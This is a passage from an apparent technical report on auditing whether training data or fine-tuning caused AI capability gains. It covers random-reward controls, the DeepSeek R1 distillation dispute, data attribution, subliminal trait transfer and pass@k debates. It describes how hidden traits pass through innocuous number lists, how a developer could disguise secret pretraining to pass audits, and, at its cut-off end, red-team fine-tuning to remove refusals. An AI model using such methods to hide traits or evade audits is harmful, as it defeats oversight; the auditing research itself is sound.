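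The conclusion also applies only to the model tested. Mao and colleagues found that OLMo-2 at the end of pretraining started at 2.5% on their arithmetic problems and gained 79.5 points from correct rewards but only 4.3 from random ones. An auditor who ran the control on that copy would conclude that correct rewards were essential, but the copy that gained 26.8 points from random rewards had received only about 0.1% more training data. Of twelve copies from that later stage of training, only three gained more than 10 points on average, and one lost almost 12.

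Even with a single copy, one control run could easily mislead. The average gain of 26.8 points came from eight runs. Four ended with scores between 59% and 77.5%, while the other four showed little or no improvement on average.

### A control for a suspect dataset

Suppose a critic suspects that the hypothetical developer's model improved from 24% to 30% on exploit tasks because a few thousand of the fine-tuning files contain attack techniques. The developer could replace those files with ones that contain no attack techniques but have the same length, programming language and difficulty, then repeat the fine-tuning from the same saved copy of the model.

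If the control model scores 29%, the attack files added about one point and the rest of the fine-tuning added about five. The developer could say the gain did not depend on the attack files, but could not say the fine-tuning was harmless. If the control model scores 24%, the attack files were needed for the gain.

Replacing files is only one option, and each has its own weakness.

| Control | What stays the same | How it could mislead |
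|---|---|---|
| Replace the attack files with ordinary code | Amount and style of training | Ordinary bug fixes may also teach attacks |
| Hide the key steps of each attack | Topic and surrounding code | The model may work out the missing steps |
| Pair each attack with the wrong program | Vocabulary and format | Learning nonsense may lower the score |
| In reinforcement learning, keep the tasks but randomise the rewards | Practice on the tasks | Random rewards may strengthen attack skills the model already has |

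A control can fail by leaving some of the ingredient in or by doing damage of its own. Damage makes the attack files look more important than they were, which is a false alarm. Leaking some of the ingredient into the control is worse for a safety team, because the control model then improves too and the attack files look harmless. Leaks are easy to miss. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that tried to train on wrong answers and found that 16.4% of them were correct. The wrong answers that Shao and colleagues rewarded may also have leaked some of the ingredient, since many were close to the right ones.

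Random rewards are a cleaner control. Mao and colleagues prove that they carry no information about which answers are correct, as long as nothing else in the training depends on correctness. A developer can easily break that condition, for example by training with random rewards but keeping whichever saved copy does best on the exploit tasks, because the correct answers then influence the result.

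It can also help to remove several ingredients in turn. Mao and colleagues took a copy of OLMo-2 that scored 20.5% and trained it with random rewards on questions made of random tokens. When the prompt still began with an instruction to solve a maths problem, the best of 32 runs reached 68.5%. When they removed the instruction too, no run ever scored above 23%. At least for this copy, a large gain required some cue about the task, but not correct rewards or real questions. The developer could similarly remove the working attacks, then the vulnerable programs, and then any mention of security.

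A finding of no difference is convincing only if the experiment could have detected one. The developer can check this by training another version on material known to teach attacks, as a positive control. If that version doesn't improve either, the tasks may be too hard or the training too short, and the comparison provides little evidence about the effect of the suspect files.

These controls take many training runs, because each version needs several random seeds. Shao and colleagues could do that many because one run took about a day on eight GPUs. The developer of a frontier model would probably have to run most of the controls on smaller models.

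## Ruling out a source of training data

The simplest way to rule out a source of training data as the cause of a capability gain is to show that the model never trained on it. This is often difficult because text from the source can reach the model indirectly and developers seldom publish their training data. The best-known such dispute concerns R1, a model that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek released in January 2025. R1 writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers, as does OpenAI's o1, released four months earlier.

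According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, media reports suggested that OpenAI researchers thought DeepSeek had trained R1 on the outputs of OpenAI's models. Training a model on a stronger model's outputs is called distillation. Just Security reports that in 2024 Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek extract large amounts of data through OpenAI's API.

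### What DeepSeek denied

DeepSeek replied in September 2025, when *Nature* published its paper on R1. It told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. In the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the company writes that it pretrained R1's base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, only on ordinary web pages and e-books. It says it did not intentionally add OpenAI-generated data in the last phase of pretraining, but admits that some of the web pages contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models.

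The effect is the same whether or not DeepSeek intended this. The base model trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so if only 0.01% of them came from OpenAI's models, that would still be about 1.5 billion.

R1's later training reused non-reasoning examples from the fine-tuning data of DeepSeek-V3, the company's ordinary chat model. The denials about pretraining and reasoning examples do not cover this data.

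DeepSeek writes that V3-Base's mathematical and programming pretraining data contained a great deal of step-by-step reasoning, which enabled the model to produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from. OpenAI's answers on the web could therefore have influenced R1's reasoning through the base model.

That path could matter a lot, because reinforcement learning cannot reward a correct answer that never appears. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist who refereed the paper, explains in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* that if the model makes 15 guesses at a problem and all are wrong, it learns nothing from that problem. If each guess has a chance p of being right, independently of the others, then

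*chance of at least one right guess = 1 − (1 − p)¹⁵.*

This is 1.5% if p is 0.1%, and 54% if p is 5%. If OpenAI's answers had raised p from 0.1% to 5% on hard problems, R1 would still have learned from its own attempts, as DeepSeek says, but without OpenAI's answers it would have had nothing to learn from on most of those problems.

### A model older than o1

DeepSeek also offered an experiment in which it applied reinforcement learning to Qwen2-Math-7B, a small mathematical model from August 2024. Since o1 came out that September, o1's outputs cannot have been in the model's pretraining data. The same rule lets an auditor exclude causal arrows from later events to earlier ones. DeepSeek could not use this timing argument for V3-Base, which came out in December 2024.

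The table gives the results on AIME, the mathematics competition that Shao and colleagues also used, along with other scores from the supplement.

| Model | Training after pretraining | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Math-7B-Instruct | Ordinary instruction training | 7.9% | 4.6% |
| Qwen2-Math-7B-Zero | Reinforcement learning | 22.3% | 18.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Zero | Reinforcement learning | 47.0% | – |
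| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Fine-tuning on R1's outputs | 72.6% | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Several stages, including reinforcement learning | 79.8% | – |

The result on AIME 2025 is useful because the base model predates the questions and so could not have memorised them. The model trained with reinforcement learning still led by 13.5 points (about four questions), almost as much as on AIME 2024.

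The comparison is imperfect because Qwen2-Math-7B-Instruct is a different fine-tuned version of the model, and the supplement gives no score for the base model without reinforcement learning. Some of the lead may also come from eliciting abilities the model already had, as happened when a related Qwen model improved after training on random rewards.

The timing argument rules out o1 as a source, but not older models. DeepSeek writes that it chose this model to ensure that the base had seen no reasoning traces. That claim seems too strong, because GPT-4 had been available since March 2023 and people had posted plenty of its step-by-step answers online before August 2024.

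Even a perfect version of this experiment would show only that reinforcement learning can improve reasoning without o1's outputs. It would not show what R1 would have scored without OpenAI's outputs. R1 could have benefited from both, and the small model's 22.3% is far below R1's 79.8%, a gap that OpenAI's outputs could help explain.

Two other findings in the supplement make the suspected route look more important. At 32 billion parameters, fine-tuning on a stronger model's outputs gave a score 25.6 points higher than reinforcement learning alone. This shows how effective distillation can be, though not that DeepSeek distilled OpenAI's outputs. DeepSeek also reports that reinforcement learning had repeatedly failed on its earlier models with 7 and 16 billion parameters. Success therefore depends on the base model, which is where OpenAI's answers would have entered.

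The experts Scientific American interviewed were fairly satisfied. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, said the rebuttal was as convincing as any that a publication could offer. Lewis Tunstall, another referee, could not be completely sure that R1 had not trained on OpenAI's examples, but thought replications by other groups had shown that the examples were probably unnecessary. That conclusion is reasonable and may be enough for someone who wants to know whether DeepSeek could build such a model again, but it is weaker evidence about how DeepSeek built R1.

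In *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*, an AI governance researcher objects that DeepSeek's main paper describes the training data in a single sentence, as all coming from the internet. The supplement gives counts for the mathematical problems and the code, but not their exact sources or how DeepSeek collected them. Without that information, outsiders cannot estimate how much of the text came from OpenAI's models.

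### The American accusations

Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic accused DeepSeek and other Chinese companies early in 2026 of large-scale distillation. The White House made similar accusations in April, which the Chinese embassy in Washington called "pure slander", according to Lawfare.

The most detailed allegations are in a September 2026 advisory by the NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. The agencies say that DeepSeek distilled twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. If the agencies are right, DeepSeek deliberately used the suspected source. DeepSeek's narrower statements could still be literally true if the outputs went only into non-reasoning examples.

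The models' release dates also weaken part of the accusation. At least eight of the twelve, including Claude 3.7 and Grok 4, came out after January 2025, so they cannot have contributed to the original R1, though they may have contributed to later versions. Three of them, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in August or September 2025, which fits poorly with the dates the agencies gave.

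The agencies' list includes GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which are both older than Qwen2-Math-7B, but not o1. DeepSeek's experiment therefore rules out o1 as a source of training data, but not the two models on the list.

The agencies give no estimate of how much distillation improved R1. They say that DeepSeek targeted reasoning, but the specific skills they list are mostly ones like legal work, writing and question answering. Access logs can show that someone collected a model's outputs, but not what another model learned from them.

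### Training with and without the source

The most direct test is to train the model again without the suspected data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, did this for text related to biological threats. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on all the data and some on filtered data:

1. They drew up a list of key terms from 24,453 documents on biology that could help with weapons as well as medicine.
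2. They removed every training document that contained at least two of the terms. This strict filter took out 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining and 9.36% in a shorter final stage.
3. They trained every model on 550 billion tokens, repeating a little of the filtered data to make up the total.

The third step prevents the filtered models from doing worse simply because they trained less. O'Brien and colleagues also tried a milder version, in which a small language model reviewed the flagged documents in the final stage and put the harmless ones back.

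Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the original multiple-choice test, where random guessing would score 25%. A model can do well without knowing any biology, which would hide a real difference in knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also made a 1,076-question version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the alternatives. The filtered models did no better than chance on this version.

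The knowledge seems to have been missing rather than hidden. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of the relevant biology, and the models still resisted learning it much more than models with safeguards added after pretraining. The removed text was therefore necessary for most of this knowledge, at least within that amount of training.

In the same experiment, the filtered models did about as well as the others on tests of general knowledge and common sense, so the removed text probably contributed little to those skills. An equivalence test showing that the difference fell within a set margin would strengthen that conclusion.

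A filter that misses some of the suspect data would make the source look less important than it is. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately removed too much rather than too little, which helps to avoid this mistake. But this also removes some harmless text, and losing that text could cause a fall in the score.

Removing a source also affects only what the model learns from it. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage with the answer in the prompt, the filtered models used the passage well. If a model can search the web, leaving a source out of its training may hardly change what its users can do.

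DeepSeek could run a similar test. It says R1 cost $294,000 on top of about $6 million for the base model, so a large company could afford to train both again. Filtering the training data would be the difficult part, because a list of key terms can find documents about viruses, but nobody has a list that separates GPT-4's solution to an algebra problem from a teacher's.

Reasoning may also be harder to remove than facts. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works best for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents. Step-by-step reasoning appears in textbooks, forums and code, so a model could still learn it from them if OpenAI's answers were removed. That would be another case of redundant causes.

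### Estimating the effect without retraining

Training data attribution tries to estimate what removing a document would do without actually retraining the model. Many methods use influence functions, which give each training document d a score for a particular answer q:

*score = (gradient for q) × H⁻¹ × (gradient for d)*

A gradient shows how changing each of the model's weights would change its error on a piece of text. H describes how steeply the total training error rises as the weights move away from their current values, and so how far one document can move them. The score is high if training on the document moves the weights in a direction that makes the answer more likely.

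*MAGIC* (2025) goes further by calculating the derivative through the whole training run. This shows how the output would respond if each document counted very slightly more or less. According to *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026), the calculation costs about as much as the training itself, and a single one for each test question gives predictions for removing any set of documents:

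*predicted change = −(sum of the derivatives of the removed documents).*

By the usual measures these predictions are almost exact, but they assume that the effects of different data add up. In the hypothetical case where either the ordinary code or the security puzzles would have been enough, giving slightly less weight to one of them does not change the score, so the derivatives are close to zero. The formula therefore predicts that removing both would have no effect, but doing so would lower the score by six points.

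Researchers usually check attribution methods by retraining a model on many random halves of its data. The method predicts which halves will give the best results, and the linear datamodeling score measures how well the predicted order matches the real one. The score is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for a useless prediction. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026) reports a score of 0.464 for EK-FAC, a widely used influence method, on GPT-2, a small language model with 124 million parameters.

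Luck in the retraining lowers that score, but not by much. Vary and colleagues give a correction, in which λ is the variance from luck divided by the variance from the choice of data, and R is the number of training runs for each half:

*corrected score ≈ measured score × √(1 + λ/R).*

For GPT-2, λ was typically 0.39 and R was 5, so the corrected score is about 0.48. Most of the error therefore comes from the attribution method. The correction matters more for an image classifier in the same study, where λ was 3.43.

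Even a score of 1 would not show that a source had no effect, because the score measures only whether the predictions are in the right order. A method could rank every half correctly and still underestimate every effect tenfold. Each random half also leaves out only about half of each source, whereas a developer accused of using one source needs to know what happens when that source is removed entirely.

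These checks also require a lot of retraining, so they are done at a small scale. *LoRIF* (2026) needed 2,550 training runs to measure the effect of removing 50 individual examples from a set of 1,024, because it repeated each removal with 50 random seeds.

Researchers can instead teach a model invented facts, so that they know exactly which documents each fact came from. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this with a model of 4 billion parameters in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*. A method called TRAK found the right document about 90% of the time when the model learned each made-up programming function from one document, but found less than 10% of the right documents when it learned each function from 50. Another method, EK-FAC, fell from 70% to 45%. A simple search for matching words did well throughout, because the invented names were distinctive.

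Part of the problem is that gradients shrink as a model becomes more confident. The usual gradient contains the factor 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives the correct next token, so the factor falls from 0.5 at p = 50% to 0.01 at p = 99%. A document can therefore get a low score because the model has learned its contents thoroughly. Yu and colleagues removed this factor and counted only the highest-scoring tokens in each document, which raised the share of correct documents found by 35 to 72 percentage points across several methods.

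A low attribution score is weak evidence that a source did not contribute to the gain, particularly if the model could have learned the same skill from many other documents. A high score is still a good reason to investigate the source.

### Records that outsiders can check

Developers may also give a false account of what they trained on. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) proposes that developers give an auditor a training transcript, including the data, the code and copies of the model saved during the run. The auditor can start from one saved copy, repeat the next stretch of training and see whether the result is close to the next copy. Checking every stretch would mean repeating the whole run, so the auditor would check a sample.

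It is easier to confirm that a developer used some data than that it used nothing else. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) points out that a developer could secretly train on a private dataset first and present the result as the untrained starting point. All later training would then pass an audit. Similarly, an auditor who checked only R1's reinforcement learning would miss any answers from OpenAI's models in the pretraining data. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists as an unsolved problem how to prove that a model was not trained on a particular dataset.

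Developers also dislike handing over their data and weights. A zero-knowledge proof can show that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, a system in which the developer commits to a dataset and a set of weights, so that it cannot swap them later, and then proves that training on the data produced the weights. Auditors can then request calculations on the hidden data, which might include a count of the documents that mention a certain virus. Zero-knowledge proofs of training are still at an early stage, though *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) applies the idea to fine-tuning.

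If a complete and verified record showed that a source was absent in every form, the auditor would need no margin or comparison run, because data the model never received cannot have affected it directly. But the auditor must also be able to recognise the source. For example, proof that DeepSeek used exactly the web pages it claims would not show how many of them contained OpenAI's answers.

### Traits hidden in unrelated data

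Even reading every document may not be enough. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues discovered what they called subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from data that seem to have nothing to do with it. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

1. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats.
2. The teacher continues lists of random three-digit numbers.
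3. The researchers discard every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. They fine-tune a "student" model on the remaining lists, without the instruction about cats.
5. They ask the student for its favourite animal, and it names cats much more often than before.

An auditor who read the lists would find nothing about animals. Cloud and colleagues found that the effect depended on the teacher and student sharing a base model. Their explanation is that when both start from the same weights, a student trained to imitate one output of the teacher also becomes more like the teacher in other ways.

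Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found weaker transfer between less closely related models. They fine-tuned many small students and counted those that favoured the teacher's animal more than any control student did. For the students counted, the last column gives the typical rise in the probability of naming that animal.

| Teacher and student | Share of students above all controls | Median rise (points) |
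|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different order of pretraining data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same order of pretraining data | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different designs (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

The first four rows are for versions of Pythia, a small research model. Part of the signal is how often the teacher uses each number. When Tang and colleagues drew numbers at random with those same frequencies, 40% to 92% of the transfer remained in Pythia, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo.

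The effect can weaken or disappear when the prompt or training method changes. Nief and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen model on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves. When they tested this student with the same system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation) as in training, it mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers, up from 8.9% before fine-tuning. With an empty system prompt, the figure was only 12.9%, so an auditor who used the wrong prompt could easily miss the trait. The effect also vanished when they trained all of the model's weights instead of a small add-on, although Tang and colleagues did observe it with full training in Pythia.

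Most of these experiments concern preferences for animals, which are very different from the ability to attack software. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) mentions work in which capabilities also passed between models, but its example is predicting the outputs of a small, randomly initialised network. There is little reason to think that R1 acquired its reasoning this way, especially as DeepSeek and OpenAI presumably started from different base models.

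Subliminal learning is a more realistic concern when a developer trains a new model on the outputs of its own earlier ones. The hypothetical developer could delete every file about attacks and still fine-tune on ordinary code written by a teacher model that knows how to attack software. To check whether the skill passes through such code, it could train a second student on code written by a version of the teacher without the skill. Tang and colleagues used a similar control, a placebo teacher trained on documents that didn't mention animals.

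Training data that seems unlikely to help can also raise a model's score. O'Brien and colleagues took some of their models trained on filtered data and also trained them on deliberately false biology, expecting this to suppress the knowledge further. Instead, the false material often raised the models' scores on the biology test, perhaps because it made them familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

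## Whether the capability was there before the change

Even when fine-tuning clearly raised a model's score, the developer can argue that it only elicited a skill the model already had. Researchers distinguish this from teaching or creating a capability. Random rewards, for example, largely elicited an existing skill in Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

To prove the defence in the invented case, the developer has to get the predecessor, without the fine-tuning, to solve the exploit tasks that only the new model has solved. Matching the new model's 30% isn't enough, because the predecessor could reach 30% by solving different tasks.

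### Getting the best out of the earlier model

An ordinary test of the predecessor is a poor guide to what it can do. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) asked pretrained Llama 3 models to judge whether claims were true and whether maths solutions were correct. Even with a carefully optimised prompt, the models often did no better than random guessing. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on their own labels. An algorithm searched for labels that didn't contradict each other and that the model could easily predict from one another. On both tasks, this worked about as well as fine-tuning on the correct labels.

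That training used no outside answers, so the models must already have had most of what they needed. Other kinds of strong elicitation are harder to interpret. If the developer fine-tunes the predecessor on worked exploits to bring out an existing skill, the predecessor may instead learn the skill from them.

Failure to elicit a skill doesn't prove that the model lacks it. Wen and colleagues made a test in which the better of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun, and their elicitation method did no better than chance. The model could presumably spot the word "sun", but nothing indicated that the word decided which poem was better.

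The comparison between the two models can therefore go wrong in both directions.

| Mistake | Measured gain | Effect on the developer's defence |
|---|---|---|
| Weak elicitation of the earlier model | Too large | A true defence may fail |
| Weak elicitation of the later model | Too small | A false defence may pass |
| Elicitation that teaches the earlier model the skill | Too small | A false defence may pass |

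For an auditor worried about false reassurance, weak elicitation of the earlier model is the least bad of these mistakes. But it may still lead the developer to conclude that the fine-tuning created the skill, remove the fine-tuning, and wrongly believe the skill is gone.

### How much the model learned from the data

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, try to separate teaching from elicitation by measuring how much useful information a model takes from its training data. Their method is based on compression, since a label takes fewer bits to record when the model predicts it better. If a model gives the correct label a probability of p, an efficient code needs −log₂ p bits, which is 1 bit if p is 50% and 0.15 bits if p is 90%.

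Excess description length (EDL) takes four steps to calculate:

1. Just before the model trains on each example, record how many bits its label costs.
2. Add up these costs over the first pass through the data.
3. When training is over, measure the average cost of a label on new examples of the same kind.
4. Subtract what the whole training set would have cost at that final rate.

For n examples,

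*EDL = (sum of the label costs during the first pass) − n × (final cost per new label).*

If the labels are random, the two terms are equal on average and EDL is zero. The model may memorise the training set, but this does not help it with new examples.

Two of Donoway and colleagues' toy models show how the measure works. Suppose there are 100 code patterns, some safe and some vulnerable, and a model has to label each example A or B. One model can already recognise every pattern but has not learned which letter means "vulnerable". Encoding the first label takes 1 bit and shows which letter is which, so later labels take no further bits. The model's EDL is therefore 1 bit, however many examples it is given.

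Another model knows what the letters mean but none of the patterns. It has to guess, at a cost of 1 bit, until it has seen an example of that pattern. After 100 random examples it has seen about 63 of the patterns, so its labels have cost about 63 bits. A new example has a 37% chance of showing an unknown pattern, so 100 new labels would cost 37 bits:

*EDL = 63 − 37 = 26 bits.*

| Training examples | Model that knows the patterns | Model that doesn't |
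|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 bit (0.1 per example) | 0.5 bits (0.05 per example) |
| 100 | 1 bit (0.01 per example) | 26 bits (0.26 per example) |
| 1,000 | 1 bit (0.001 per example) | 100 bits (0.10 per example) |

Both models score 50% before training and almost 100% after 1,000 examples, so an auditor can't tell from their scores which one already knew the patterns. The auditor can tell from EDL per example, which falls from the start in the model that knew them and rises at first in the other.

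A single dataset size is not enough to see this, because with only 10 examples, the model that is really learning has the lower EDL. The developer would have to fine-tune the predecessor on several amounts of data and look at the trend.

Donoway and colleagues report these patterns in models with up to 14 billion parameters. When they taught a model a related skill beforehand, the information it needed for the target task fell by a factor of about 10 to 100, and the pattern changed from teaching to elicitation. This is a good check on the method because the researchers knew the model already had that skill.

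The measure has serious limits for a developer of frontier models. So far it covers supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from examples with given answers, but not reinforcement learning. It depends on the training algorithm, so comparisons have to use the same one. Learning a new answer format can also produce a misleading burst of information early in training, so Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer itself.

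EDL is also an average over the kinds of example in the test. Tasks that need a dangerous skill could easily make up just 1% of the test. If the fine-tuning saves 5 bits on each of those tasks, the average saving is only 0.05 bits per example.

A low EDL also does not mean the fine-tuning had a small effect. In the toy example, a single bit took the knowledgeable model from 50% to 100%.

### Reweighting what the model can already reach

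*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (Li and Liu, 2026) looks at the model's answers instead of its training data. It defines a model's accessible support as the set of behaviours the model can produce within a limited budget for sampling, search and training. Training counts as elicitation if it makes behaviours in this set more likely, and as creation if it adds behaviours to the set.

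Their account borrows a formula from physics, where a system's free energy balances low energy against disorder. Here, high reward plays the part of low energy, and a penalty keeps the trained model close to the original one. The best compromise gives each answer y the probability

*q(y) = p₀(y) × exp(R(y)/β) / Z,*

where p₀(y) is its probability before training, R(y) is its reward, β is the strength of the penalty, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1.

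Suppose a model writes a working exploit in 1 attempt out of 1,000. A working exploit earns a reward of 1, a failure earns 0, and β is 0.1. Training then multiplies the odds of success by e¹⁰, or about 22,000:

*new odds = (1/999) × 22,000 ≈ 22 to 1, or a success rate of 96%.*

If β were 0.2 instead, the success rate would be only 13%. Scores can therefore jump even when training only reweights what the model could already do. A model that started with one success in a billion attempts would reach a success rate of just 0.002% with β at 0.1, and a model that started at zero would stay at zero.

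Li and Liu think ordinary sampling rarely produces some behaviours because they require a chain of unlikely steps. A model may need search, tools, or rewards for intermediate steps to reach them. They argue that reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning can each either elicit a capability or create one, depending on where the successful examples come from.

This account's main weakness is that the answer depends on the budget, meaning how many attempts the model is allowed. A model that succeeds on average once in 1,000 attempts has about a 10% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts, a 63% chance in 1,000, and is almost certain to succeed in 10,000. A developer could therefore choose a budget that supports its defence. Li and Liu accept that accessible support depends on the budget and has no single correct estimator. They argue from theory, not from experiments of their own.

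The formula also describes the result of ideal training. In practice, the model would almost certainly never produce a one-in-a-billion exploit and be rewarded for it, however small β was.

Long tasks blur the distinction further. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that the chance of completing a chain of steps falls exponentially with its length. For a chain of 20 independent steps,

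*70% success at each step: 0.70²⁰ ≈ 0.08%*

*95% success at each step: 0.95²⁰ ≈ 36%.*

Training that only makes each step more reliable could turn an attack that almost never works into one that works a third of the time. Before the training, the model could do the individual steps but not the complete attack, at least on a modest budget. Real exploits often involve many steps, so a developer who says "the model already had the skills" may be right about each step even though the model could not carry out the full exploit.

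### Does reinforcement learning create capabilities?

The usual way to find out what a model can reach is to give it many attempts. Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. For a single problem with a chance p of success on each attempt, it is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, as in the example of R1's 15 guesses. In practice, researchers make n attempts, count the c correct ones, and work out how often a random selection of k attempts would include a correct one:

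*pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k),*

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. They then average this over all the problems.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) used pass@k to compare models before and after reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models usually caught up and overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. The table shows one of their experiments with Qwen2.5-7B, on 821 hard mathematics problems that the model hadn't trained on.

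| Training steps | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Yue and colleagues conclude that the training made correct answers more frequent but did not add new kinds of reasoning. On the AIME 2024 competition, one original model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and its trained version solved 19, all of them among those 23. By contrast, distillation from a stronger model increased the share of problems solved at least once, at every number of attempts they tested.

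The pattern is slightly less uniform than Yue and colleagues suggest. On the easier MATH-500, pass@256 rose from 96.2% to 97.2% after 150 steps, then fell to 95.4%. In the part of the programming test for which Yue and colleagues list individual results, the trained model solved 20 problems, including one that the original model never solved.

#### Lucky guesses

Pass@k can make luck look like capability. Answers in AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that picked one at random would have a 0.1% chance of being right. With 1,024 attempts, its expected score would be

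*1 − 0.999¹⁰²⁴ ≈ 64%.*

A real model may guess better than chance, because it can often rule out most of the possible answers. Large values of k therefore favour a model with varied guesses, and reinforcement learning tends to make a model's answers less varied.

To rule out lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues removed AIME questions that the model could sometimes answer without reasoning, then read the correct answers to the hardest questions left. The original model gave at least one soundly reasoned answer to 5 of 6 such questions, which is encouraging but a very small sample. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) used another model to check the reasoning behind every correct answer and counted only the sound ones. Manual inspection for the same paper showed that the original model frequently reached correct answers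 through flawed reasoning, so plain pass@k probably overstates the mathematical ability of original models.

Programming offers cleaner evidence because passing a full set of software tests by luck is nearly impossible. Yue and colleagues found that the curves cross in much the same way there. Exploits are similarly hard to produce by luck, as long as the grader accepts only real ones.

#### The reply from longer training

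Researchers at Nvidia replied in 2025 with ProRL, short for prolonged reinforcement learning. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on a broad mix of tasks, including logic puzzles. The trained model outperformed the original on many tasks even when both were allowed many attempts, and it solved some tasks that the original had failed every time. The gains were largest where the original model was weakest. These findings are compatible with those of Yue and colleagues, who mostly studied shorter training on mathematics and programming, where the original models were already fairly strong.

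Later tests have been less favourable to the ProRL result. *MATH-Beyond* (2025) collected mathematics problems that common open models with up to 8 billion parameters could not solve in 1,024 attempts, and the ProRL model did poorly on them. The test was demanding for such a small model and did not cover logic puzzles. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) compared twenty published models, including a later version of ProRL, with their starting points. It concluded that training mostly helped models finish within the length limit and answer more reliably, and rarely enabled them to solve new problems. Its main set contained only problems that the starting model in one of its experiments could sometimes solve, which limited how many newly solved problems it could find, but it also checked the conclusion on 671 unfiltered physics problems.

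Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, object that a falling pass@256 can hide real gains. If a model solves a problem once in 8 training attempts, its success rate is probably around 12.5%, and its pass@256 is already almost 100%. More training on that problem can't raise pass@256, but it can make the model's answers less varied, so that it stops solving some other problems. In their experiment, some problems that the original model had failed 256 times became solvable during training, but more became unsolvable.

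Some of those apparent gains may be luck. A model with a 0.3% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 46% chance of failing all 256 attempts. It would then have a 54% chance of solving the problem in another 256, without any training. The other experiment avoids this issue because it compares total scores. After training only on problems it had failed in all 8 attempts, the model's pass@256 was higher than the original model's on two hard tests. But a training method based on the same idea changed pass@256 by less than half a point on three of four tests. On the fourth, AIME 2025, it added ten points, which is only three questions.

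*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) gives a compatible explanation of the losses, suggesting that they are concentrated in problems the original model solves only occasionally. If the success rate is 1%, a batch of 8 attempts contains no correct answer 92% of the time, so training may settle on a wrong approach before the model samples the right one.

A rise in pass@k doesn't prove that training created a capability, either. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) tracked a small OLMo-2 model on school mathematics. Its pass@1 rose from 58.0% to 61.3% and its pass@256 from 94.5% to 96.9%. They argue that the knowledge was already there, which is plausible for the original 94.5% but not established for the additional 2.4 points. Training could have produced that gain by reweighting answers the model could already give, because raising the success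 rate on a problem from 0.2% to 0.6% raises pass@256 from 40% to 79%.

On balance, the kind of reinforcement learning that these researchers studied seems mostly to make existing skills more reliable. Most of the experiments used models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and problems with a single checkable answer. A frontier developer trains much larger models for longer, often on tasks in which the models use tools and learn from the results, and Li and Liu would expect such training to create more new skills. The developer therefore can't defend itself just by citing Yue and colleagues and has to test its own earlier model.

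### Worst-case fine-tuning

Sampling a model many times may still miss what a determined user could get out of it. In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of models whose weights anyone can download and modify. Before the release, it tried to find out how dangerous the larger one, gpt-oss-120b, could become. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, imagined an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget of perhaps several million dollars, and did what such an attacker might do:

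1. They used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests, until it almost never refused.
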